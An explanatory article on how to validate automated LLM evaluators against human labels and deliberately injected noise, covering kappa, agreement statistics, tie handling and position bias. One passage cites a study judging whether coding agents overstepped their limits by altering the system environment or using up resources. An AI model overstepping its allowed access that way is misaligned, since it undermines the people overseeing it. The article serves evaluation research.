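# Validating language-model evaluators with human labels and injected noise

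## What an automated evaluator is and how it can be tested

An automated evaluator is a program that judges the output of another system. Today it is usually a large language model with a prompt and a scoring guide, also called an LLM judge or an autograder. A software company might use one to check whether its support chatbot gives correct answers, and a safety team might use one to count how often a model gives dangerous advice. Because evaluators make mistakes, testers have people judge some of the same outputs and compare the verdicts. Testers can also damage the material on purpose and check whether the evaluator's verdicts change. This damage, called injected noise, can be anything from random typos to a single planted error, as long as the tester knows its kind and amount.

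### What goes in and what comes out

An evaluator normally receives the request given to the system being graded, that system's output, instructions explaining the job, and a scoring guide, or rubric, that describes what an output must do to earn each grade. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) got their best results by putting all of this into one prompt. The grading instruction and the description of each possible score stayed fixed, while the question and the response changed from item to item. The prompt can also include a reference answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as useful for factual questions that the evaluator may not be able to answer itself.

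An automated evaluator returns a pass or fail, a score on a scale, or a preference between two outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a sample prompt for a single rating from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written before the score. A single number is convenient, but it doesn't show how an answer did on each criterion. A clear answer with a false claim and a clumsy answer that is entirely true could both get a 6.

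*Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats the evaluator as a measuring instrument made up of a model version, prompt, rubric, scale, threshold and decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words). On this view, a validation result applies to the whole combination and may no longer hold if any part changes. Even the order of the scoring criteria can affect scores. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, built a tool for auditing evaluators and ran it on 250 conversations that the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded from 1 to 10. Reordering the criteria without changing their content moved the score by more than a point in 15.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% when the unmodified items were run again. One item's average fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

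People use automated evaluators mostly because they save time and money. Dev and colleagues compared their best evaluator, which used GPT-4.1, with groups of three non-experts per task, taking expert grades as the standard. The evaluator needed less than a thousandth of the time and money. Its average error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on school essays, and the difference on biology answers was too small to count. The comparison included only six non-experts, and Dev and colleagues call it a preliminary pilot, but the savings would still be large even if their estimate were far off. Another reason is consistency, because the same grader and rubric can be used for every system in a comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that measure advanced AI, gives both reasons. It also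 tells readers to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This is necessary because evaluators have a mixed record of reliability and can have systematic biases, according to *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute.

### What "trustworthiness" covers

Trustworthiness is the general word for the property that an evaluator judges. It may mean that an answer is correct, safe or faithful to a source document. Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* that in machine learning the word usually covers several qualities, including robustness, security, transparency, fairness and safety. For programs that sort text into categories, they prefer a narrower meaning, in which a system is trustworthy if it is "right for the right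 reasons". More formally, the system has to work properly in a given context, and the person relying on it has to be justified in believing that it does.

Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, define a trustworthy prediction as one that is correct and based on plausible reasoning. They distinguish trustworthiness from trust, which is an attitude people can have towards a system that does not deserve it. Plausibility is a limited test, because an explanation can convince a reader without describing how the system reached its answer.

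Whether an agent passes an evaluation can depend on how trustworthiness is defined. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check. The agent passes if trustworthiness means a correct outcome, but fails if it means being right for the right reasons. An evaluator that reads only the reply cannot detect the skipped check, because the customer gets the same polite reply either way. Two studies that define trustworthiness differently can therefore both report how well an evaluator detects "untrustworthy" outputs while measuring different things.

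### Human labels and the confusion matrix

To compare an evaluator with people, researchers need a validation set, a collection of items that people have already judged. A human label is one person's verdict on one item. Because people disagree, researchers in most studies reduce each item's human labels to a gold label, the single verdict they treat as correct.

There is no standard way to do this. Cho and colleagues had two people label each item, added a third when the two differed, and discarded the item if all three disagreed. They also dropped any item whose category a labeller had guessed wrongly, which left 328 of the 501 items. Items that pass this kind of filter are probably the clearer ones, so a good result on them is weaker evidence about unclear cases. Dev and colleagues averaged the grades of three biologists with doctorates, but warned that human graders make errors too. Mohammadi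 avoided human labels by starting from scripted runs that were correct by design and planting one fault in each copy, so the right verdict was known from the start.

Once every item has a gold label, a confusion matrix counts the items with each combination of gold label and evaluator verdict. Suppose humans label 20 of 200 outputs as bad, and the evaluator flags 10 outputs, all among those 20.

| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator passes it | Total |
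|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Good output | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The evaluator is right about 190 of the 200 outputs, so its accuracy is 95%. Its recall, the share of truly bad outputs that it flags, is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Its false alarm rate, the share of truly good outputs that it flags, is zero. Accuracy is high despite the low recall because 180 of the 200 outputs are good, so even a program that passed every output would be 90% accurate.

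This affects which evaluator people choose. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two evaluators on 1,000 outputs, 200 of them bad. One catches 40 of the bad outputs with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 84%. The other catches 50 with 20 false alarms, for an accuracy of 83%. They prefer the second because they give equal weight to performance on bad outputs and on good ones. The second is only slightly better by that measure, though, and someone for whom each false alarm causes serious problems could reasonably pick the first.

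Like accuracy, recall can mislead when reported alone. In Mohammadi's experiment, one evaluator, a small model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 clean runs.

### Where noise can enter

A test with injected noise needs an expected result, which depends on where the noise is added. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts edits by whether they change the correct verdict. The size of an edit is a poor guide to this, because swapping two words can turn a careful scientific claim into an exaggerated one, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave the claim's strength unchanged.

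If the damage goes into the judged output, the score should fall. For example, a tester might change one step in a correct solution to a maths problem so that it no longer follows, then ask for a new verdict. Hassell and colleagues run such tests only on outputs that are not already at the bottom of the scale, since those cannot score any lower. They also leave out preferences between two outputs, because a damaged answer may still be better than the other one. The damage must also change the text that the evaluator reads. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types left the agent's final reply untouched. A 14-billion-parameter evaluator that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Its paired discrimination (the flag rate on damaged items minus the flag rate on the clean items they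 came from) was therefore zero.

Damaging the evidence or input that an evaluator reads, by contrast, should lower its accuracy, because the correct verdict stays the same but the evaluator has less information to judge from. A negative film review, for example, is still negative when it is full of typos. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, test this by dropping words, swapping letters and adding typos. They call the amount of noise its severity, and each word is more likely to be altered at higher severity. They plot accuracy against severity to get a noise-response curve, then check whether a straight line fitted to the points slopes downwards.

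These two kinds of test are easy to confuse because some edits to the input change the correct verdict. One of Hassell and colleagues' tests adds a requirement to the user's request but leaves the answer unchanged. The answer now fails to meet that requirement, so its score should drop.

Researchers can also add noise earlier, to the training data of the system under test. Cho and colleagues trained about 1,600 text classifiers, some on clean data and others on data in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples were noisy. In one version, they attached the same irrelevant sentence to every noisy example of a category, so that a classifier could learn to spot the sentence and ignore the topic. Their automatic checker should then give the classifier a lower score on average. Nobody knows in advance which of the classifier's predictions will rest on the planted sentence and which will still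 have good reasons behind them, so the test provides an expected trend across systems but no gold label for any single item.

The last kind of change is a harmless edit, such as reformatting an answer or swapping the order of two candidates. It serves as a control because it should not change the verdict. Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the evaluator is judging. For example, making a text more formal should affect a verdict about tone but not one about accuracy.

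A test of an evaluator needs both harmless and damaging edits, because an evaluator that always gives the same verdict passes any test made only of harmless edits, and one that changes its verdict after every edit passes any test made only of damaging ones. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on seven evaluators that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With cut-offs set to keep verdicts stable under harmless edits, the evaluators kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time after such edits, but they changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit changed the correct verdict.

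### Three uses of an evaluator

How good an evaluator has to be depends on how people use its verdicts. Ranking systems is the use that tolerates the most error. The evaluator from the table, with its recall of 50% and no false alarms, would report failure rates of about 5% and 10% for two systems that actually fail 10% and 20% of the time. Both figures are too low, but the better system still ranks first. Collot and colleagues show that an evaluator multiplies the true gap between two systems by its recall minus its false alarm rate, which is 0.5 here. This assumes that it makes errors at the same rates on both systems. If one system's failures are more obvious, the evaluator may catch more of them and rank the two in the wrong order.

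Estimating a failure rate is harder. Reporting 5% when the true rate is 10% would be a serious mistake in a safety assessment. Even a correct total can mislead. If the evaluator had also flagged ten good outputs, it would have reported 20 failures in 200, which is the true rate, but half of its flags would have been wrong and it would still have missed half of the bad outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates failure rates using the evaluator's recall and false alarm rate.

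An evaluator needs to be most accurate when it decides single cases, because its errors no longer average out. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the top-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, since for some prompts all the responses were poor. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and about two-thirds of the pairs had tied scores.

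Single decisions are even harder when failures are rare. Mohammadi's reply-only evaluator had a recall of 61% and a false alarm rate of 33%. If 5% of real cases were faulty, only 9% of its flags would be correct. The harm from these errors depends on the evaluator's power. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) argues that a weak evaluator is harmless when it only breaks ties between acceptable answers, but dangerous when it can overrule a correct consensus. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tries to rank individual verdicts by risk, using signs such as how uncertain the evaluator is and how much its answer shifts under small changes.

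### Four views of validation

Researchers disagree about which evidence should count most. Some hold that an evaluator is valid when its verdicts match human labels well enough, often by a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Others think a single gold label hides real disagreement among people, so they check whether the evaluator's verdicts fall within the range that people give. A third group relies mainly on deliberately damaging the material, and expects verdicts to change when the material gets worse and stay the same when it does not. A fourth group accepts that evaluators will be imperfect, and would measure their errors on labelled items and correct the final figures for them.

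## The case for testing agreement with human labels

With unlimited time and money, a team that wanted to know whether its chatbot gives helpful answers would ask people to read every one. An evaluator stands in for those readers, so it is valid if its verdicts match the ones they would have given. For qualities like helpfulness or clarity, there is little else to check the verdicts against, because an answer is unclear if careful readers find it unclear. This is why Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human evaluation the "gold standard" for measuring preferences.

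Comparing an evaluator's verdicts with human labels can reveal errors that nobody predicted, as long as the validation set contains items that trigger them. Testers who damage answers on purpose learn only about the kinds of damage they thought of. Human labels also provide a realistic standard, because testers can measure how often two people agree before deciding how much agreement to expect from the evaluator.

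The argument is weaker for properties that don't depend on human judgment. A proof is valid or invalid whatever its readers think, so human labels are merely evidence of its validity, and they are only as reliable as the labellers. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, add that people and evaluators may agree only because they have similar biases. For these properties, testers have to check the labels before using them to check the evaluator.

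### MT-Bench and the 85% figure

MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better or whether they tied. GPT-4 compared the same answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the opening questions, they found:

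| Raters compared | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| The human majority and one person | 90% | 81% |
| Two random raters | 50% | 33% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They explain that this comparison favours GPT-4. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but an evaluator that votes A agrees with two of the three people. They therefore give the majority's agreement with individual people as the upper limit. GPT-4 was 5 points below that limit when ties were excluded and 15 points below when they were counted.

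Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one was far better. The 85% is an average over answers from models such as LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, judged by the GPT-4 of 2023. It is weak evidence about whether a current evaluator can tell apart two answers from current models, which are probably much closer in quality.

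It is also unclear which human verdict to use, because a label that someone gives in one quick pass may not be the one they would defend. In the same study, people whose votes differed from GPT-4's saw its explanation. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake, while others may have deferred to a confident explanation.

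### Cohen's kappa

Percentages like these are hard to read because two raters agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose people call a share *p* of the outputs bad and the evaluator flags a share *q*. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "bad" on a share *pq* of the outputs and both would say "good" on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The sum of these is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

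kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

In the earlier example of 200 outputs, people called 10% bad and the evaluator flagged 5%. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.86. Observed agreement is 0.95, so kappa is 0.09 / 0.14, or 0.64. A program that passed every output would agree with people 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0. An evaluator that caught 10 bad outputs and also flagged 10 good ones would have the same 90% agreement but a kappa of 0.44.

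Applying the same formula to MT-Bench, with random agreement as the baseline, turns GPT-4's 85% agreement into 0.70 and its 66% into 0.49. Large drops like these are normal. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78. One study had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. The review attributes this gap to one rating being much more common than the others, but with only two possible ratings, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60 even if both were equally common.

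Kappa can be much lower for rare failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. Its kappa with human labellers was 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 for changes to the system environment and −0.02 for using up resources. The paper attributes the two low values to the rarity of those violations. When nearly every item is free of violations, the agreement expected by chance is close to 1, so a few disagreements are enough to reduce kappa to zero.

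This is true, but it doesn't show that the evaluator works. Suppose 2 of 200 outputs are bad, and the evaluator misses both and flags two good ones instead. It agrees with the human labels 98% of the time, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01. With yes-or-no labels, kappa is negative only when an evaluator flags bad outputs at a lower rate than good ones. If there are few bad outputs and few false alarms, that almost always means it caught none. It makes sense to collect more bad outputs before deciding whether the evaluator can detect them.

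### Five coefficients, one number

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that five common coefficients are equal on yes-or-no verdicts: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If either rater gives every item the same verdict, all five are undefined. Many validation studies report several coefficients as if each were separate evidence.

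Phi is Pearson's correlation when both variables are coded 0 and 1, and MCC has the same formula. The numerator is the product of the counts of the two kinds of correct verdict, minus the product of the counts of the two kinds of error. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For the 200 outputs, this gives (10 × 180 − 0 × 10) / √(20 × 180 × 10 × 190), or 0.69.

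Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. With only two labels, items with the same label tie. The 180 good outputs share the average rank 90.5 and the 20 bad ones share 190.5. Replacing the labels with these ranks only shifts and stretches the original zeros and ones, which doesn't affect Pearson's correlation.

Kendall's tau-b compares how two raters order each pair of items. The raters agree on the order when a pair contains a bad output the evaluator caught and a good one it passed, which gives 10 × 180 = 1,800 pairs. They disagree when a pair contains a missed bad output and a false alarm, and there are no such pairs here. The human labels differ within 3,600 pairs and the evaluator's verdicts differ within 1,900, so tau-b is 1,800 / √(3,600 × 1,900), which is 0.69 again.

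Kappa differs from phi only in what it divides by. Both start with the share of outputs that both raters call bad and subtract the share expected by chance, which gives 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045 in the example. Each then divides by an average of *p*(1 − *q*) = 0.095 and *q*(1 − *p*) = 0.045. Kappa uses the ordinary average, 0.070, and phi uses the geometric mean (the square root of their product), 0.065. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the two are equal only when the evaluator flags the same share of outputs as people do. A gap between kappa and phi therefore means that the evaluator flags more or fewer outputs than people do. The evaluator with 10 hits and 10 false alarms flags 10% of outputs, as people do, so its kappa and phi are both 0.44.

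The gap doesn't show whether the evaluator is too strict or too lenient, and it shrinks when the correlation is weak. Comparing the two flag rates directly is easier. Rao and Callison-Burch also point out that accuracy, kappa and phi all stay the same if misses and false alarms trade places. Suppose only 10 of the 200 outputs were bad and the evaluator caught them all but raised 10 false alarms. Its accuracy would still be 0.95, its kappa 0.64 and its phi 0.69, but its recall would be 100%, compared with 50% for the original evaluator. Distinguishing the two evaluators requires the confusion matrix, or figures such as recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct).

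A confusion matrix can also help testers find the cause of a disagreement. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared an evaluator with a human on 521 fields from bibliography entries. Kappa was 0.67, just below the 0.70 that researchers often treat as the threshold for substantial agreement. The evaluator gave one unfavourable label to 158 fields, while the human gave it to 112. Much of the difference came from two fields, the entry type and the DOI (a document's permanent identifier). When a preprint and its published version had different DOIs, the evaluator marked an error, but the human saw two versions of the same work. Without those two fields, kappa was 0.84, so the researchers could trace the mediocre score to a rule they could write down and fix. The errors barely affected the results, because exact matching had already settled 94.1% of all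 fields without an evaluator. Replacing the evaluator's labels with the human's on the sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### How much agreement varies from task to task

Supporters of human labels usually add that the labels should come from the task at hand. The best evidence for this is JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgements that Bavaresco and colleagues used to test 11 language models. The datasets cover over 70,000 items, and the properties range from grammar to safety. Where several people had judged each item, the researchers estimated a human ceiling by comparing single raters with the combined verdict. These are some of GPT-4o's results:

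| Dataset | What raters judged | GPT-4o's kappa | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-natural | Following instructions | 0.84 | – |
| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLMBar-adversarial | Following instructions, with misleading answers | 0.58 | – |
| Inferential strategies | Type of reasoning used | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Topical Chat | Quality of conversation | 0.05 | 0.58 |
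| DICES-990 | Safety of conversation | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Someone who validated GPT-4o on summaries and then used it on conversations would have gone from near-human agreement to almost none. People agreed perfectly on reasoning strategies and GPT-4o agreed with them far less, so difficulty for humans doesn't explain the drop. No model was best in every case. On the yes-or-no questions in Persona Chat, another conversation dataset, Mixtral-8x22B had an average kappa of 0.58 and GPT-4o had 0.24.

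Refusals may explain part of the weakness on safety. Models often declined to judge sensitive material, and the researchers substituted a random label whenever a model gave no usable verdict. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, which could help explain the kappa of 0.01 on a medical safety dataset. They can't explain GPT-4o's negative kappa on DICES-990, so the model did tend to disagree with people there. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher on many of the tasks, but one validation result still wouldn't apply to all of them.

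Agreement also depends on who supplies the labels. For scores on a scale, every model in JUDGE-BENCH agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features. All the models also matched human judgements better on human-written text than on text from other models, which is a problem because evaluators are usually used to judge model output.

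Agreement also depends on the rating scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected ratings from people and models on three scales across six benchmarks. The choice of scale substantially changed how well people and models agreed, and a scale from 0 to 5 gave the best agreement overall. A validation result is therefore specific to the task, the group of labellers and the scale used.

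Plain kappa also ignores the order of scores, so it treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used it for a five-level score of how well a proposed law matched the structure of the true one. The evaluator exactly matched the combined verdict of five experts only 66.7% of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.84 because most misses were by one level.

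The same study compared this value with the agreement between pairs of experts, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. Agreement between experts is a better guide than a fixed threshold such as 0.70, but the comparison is flawed because, as Zheng and colleagues noticed, a combined verdict is steadier than a single expert's and so easier to agree with. The study also compared the evaluator with each expert separately and found kappas from 0.66 to 0.88 across its three scores. This is stronger support for its conclusion that the evaluator was about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other. Replacement tests formalize this idea by checking whether an evaluator could take the place of one of the labellers.

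### Ties and "cannot assess"

Many evaluators can also answer that they don't have enough information. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that researchers dealt with such answers, and with ties, in different ways and rarely explained their choice. They show why it matters with a made-up set of 100 items, which people and an evaluator label as met, unmet or cannot assess:

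| Human label | Evaluator: met | Evaluator: unmet | Evaluator: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A researcher could drop every item that either the human or the evaluator marked "cannot assess". On the remaining 70 items, accuracy is 71% and kappa is 0.42. These figures describe how well the evaluator does when both it and the human gave a judgment. They would describe its performance on all 100 items only if abstentions were unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely.

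Another option is to count "cannot assess" as "unmet". This keeps all 100 items and gives an accuracy of 70% and a kappa of 0.39. It suits a user who will reject anything that hasn't clearly met the requirement, but it hides the difference between an evaluator that outputs "cannot assess" when the evidence is insufficient and one that outputs "unmet".

The researcher could instead keep all three labels, which gives an accuracy of 60% and a kappa of 0.37. These figures measure how well the evaluator reproduces the human verdict, including the verdict that there isn't enough evidence. With three labels, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are also no longer equal, because they depend on where "cannot assess" is placed between the other two labels. None of the three methods is wrong, but accuracy differs by 11 points between them on the same judgements, so a figure is hard to interpret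 if its method isn't reported.

Ties between two answers raise the same problem. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties are concentrated in comparisons between closely matched models. Leaving them out therefore removes many of the hardest cases, and Lee describes the resulting analysis as best-case.

### How much of "kappa deflation" is chance?

How ties are handled matters for interpreting the largest recent study of agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 evaluators from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used MT-Bench to test agreement with human preferences, JudgeBench to test whether evaluators could identify the correct one of two answers, and RewardBench to test whether they could tell a preferred answer from a rejected one. Their main finding, which they call "kappa deflation",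 is that kappa on MT-Bench was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points lower than exact match, the plain rate of agreement. They conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones, because it gives credit for agreement that occurs by chance.

Chance correction can't account for a gap that large. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.511, with an exact match of 0.849. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is one half and kappa equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so its kappa should have been about 0.70. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), but that would make the correction smaller and give a kappa of 0.77. For chance correction alone to lower 0.849 to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. With two labels, people and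 the evaluator would both have to pick the same position about 81% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced.

A better explanation is that the two statistics cover different items. Norman and colleagues define exact match as excluding ties, but they describe kappa as the standard formula and don't mention excluding ties from it. If kappa does include ties, 0.511 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of items, assuming chance agreement of one third. That is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 with ties counted. Excluding ties from their data reduced the number of comparisons between two people from 721 to 479, so at least one person had called a tie in about a third of the comparisons.

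The other two benchmarks provide a check, because their correct answers don't include ties. The last column below shows the gap that chance correction alone would produce with two equally common labels. All figures are averages over the 21 evaluators.

| Benchmark | Exact match | Reported gap to kappa | Gap from chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 39 points | 17 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 24 points | 21 points |
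| RewardBench | 91% | 10 points | 9 points |

Chance correction explains nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but less than half on MT-Bench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it accounts for about 15 of the 34 points on MT-Bench, and adding the ties back most likely accounts for the other 19. Adding the ties first and then correcting for chance gives almost the same split. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, falls below kappa when two raters use the labels at different rates. It was lower than kappa for all 21 evaluators on MT-Bench and nearly identical to it for most of them on the other two benchmarks. This hints that evaluators and people called ties at different rates on MT-Bench, although a preference for one position could have a similar effect.

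An agreement rate of 85% on MT-Bench gives too favourable an impression, mainly because it leaves out ties, the items that people found too close to call. A team that only needs to detect clear winners could reasonably use this figure, as long as it also corrects for chance. If the team will act on close comparisons, it needs to count the ties.

Norman and colleagues' results across benchmarks are less affected by this problem, and they support requiring labels from the task at hand. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 evaluators on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. The ranks exaggerate some of this movement, because the two models' kappas differed by only 0.035 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, though, Llama's kappa was 0.28 and MiniMax's was 0.72, so evaluators that predicted preferences almost equally well differed greatly in how well they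 recognised correct answers. All 21 ran with built-in reasoning off or minimised where possible, so the ranking might change with it on.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be biased

An evaluator can give the same verdict on every run and still be useless, as it would be if it always chose the first answer. Some teams nevertheless skip human labels and check only repeatability. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, the highest of the 17 evaluators they tested this way. But it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places, and on 37% of pairs in JudgeBench, where its kappa was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and reversed 12% of its MT-Bench verdicts after a swap.

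Comparison with human labels can expose this bias, but only if the position of the better answer varies. The usual RewardBench setup for evaluators that write out their verdicts puts every preferred answer first. An evaluator that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Kappa would be zero for every evaluator because the correct label never varies, which makes chance agreement equal to observed agreement. Norman and colleagues placed the answers at random and got kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

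Testers can also run every comparison in both orders, a step in Norman and colleagues' Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. *DIAL* (2026) did this with 21 evaluators and estimated each one's preference for a position separately from its preference between answers. When the researchers showed nearly all pairs in a single order, their predictions of human preferences remained stable, while those of a method that ignored order became much worse.

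## The case for using human disagreement as the standard

People often disagree with the majority label, so an evaluator's agreement score means little unless we know what a person would score on the same items. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort the relationship between two words into one of 16 types. It chose the majority label only 39% of the time, but two people agreed with each other only 33% of the time. Mistral 7B chose the majority label 78% of the time when it judged sentiment in restaurant reviews, where two people agreed 86% of the time. Gemini was doing about as well as a person and Mistral was probably doing worse, yet a team that required 70% agreement with the majority label would accept Mistral and reject Gemini.

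Supporters of this view therefore want to know whether an evaluator could replace a labeller without making the labels worse. Many teams face this decision because their alternative to using a model is to pay another person. The human ceilings that Bavaresco and colleagues estimated help answer this question, but they don't establish how far below the ceiling an evaluator can fall and still be an acceptable replacement, or how much of the gap might be due to chance.

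Disagreement can also be informative. When a chatbot's answer is accurate but far too long, one reader may reasonably call it helpful and another unhelpful. A majority label keeps only one of these judgments, so an evaluator that matches the minority counts as wrong even though its judgment is defensible.

### Leaving one labeller out

The Alternative Annotator Test needs at least three labellers, and Calderon and colleagues recommend having them label 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one labeller aside and treats the others as the standard. For each item, the researcher counts how many of the others chose the same label as the evaluator and how many chose the same label as the person set aside. Whichever matches more of the others is closer on that item, and a tie counts in favour of both. If the labels are scores on a scale, the researcher uses the distance between scores instead. The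 researcher repeats the comparison with each labeller set aside in turn.

Suppose an evaluator and a labeller tie on 70 of 100 items, the labeller is closer on 18, and the evaluator is closer on 12. The evaluator does at least as well as the labeller on 82% of items, and the labeller does at least as well as the evaluator on 88%, so the evaluator trails by 6 percentage points.

The test allows the model to trail by a margin, ε, because its labels are much cheaper than a person's. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts. A paired t-test checks whether the shortfall is reliably smaller than the margin. In the example, the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 5.5 points. With a margin of 20 points, the gap is 2.6 standard errors below the margin, and the p-value is about 0.006. With a margin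 of 10 points, it is 0.7 standard errors below, and the p-value is about 0.23.

Each labeller requires a separate t-test, and the more tests a researcher runs, the more likely the evaluator is to win one by luck. The tests also depend on each other, because each labeller is part of the standard for the others. The researcher therefore applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for this dependence and keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to at most 5%. If the evaluator wins only one of three tests, the p-value for that test must be below about 0.009, so the 0.006 in the example would still count.

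The evaluator's winning rate is the share of labellers it beats, and it passes if this rate is at least 0.5. It can beat a labeller who was closer to the others more often than it was, as happened in the example. On the tasks above, Gemini passed with a winning rate of exactly 0.5 and Mistral failed with 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With basic prompts, all six failed on two datasets, and nearly all passed on four others. Results could also differ within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

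When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin, almost every model failed with a margin below 0.05 and almost every model passed with one above 0.3. They allow the largest margin when evaluators are compared with experts, for two debatable reasons. The first is that expert labels are expensive, but their price doesn't affect how accurate an evaluator must be. The second is that experts are more reliable and therefore harder to match, but a larger margin then makes the test most lenient where the human labels are best.

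The test compares an evaluator with individual annotators, but Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible evaluator always gives the majority label, or the average score if the labels are numbers. The test therefore has a different pass mark from an ordinary agreement score but much the same target.

This measure also doesn't correct for chance. When people rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave top scores at a similar rate. It did at least as well as a randomly chosen labeller 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across the whole summary dataset, its scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels in such cases.

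### Swapping one label in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test follows each labeller across many items, which is impossible when crowd workers label only a few items each or when a dataset doesn't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues including Calderon and Reichart designed a test for these cases in *ALTRA-TEST* (2026).

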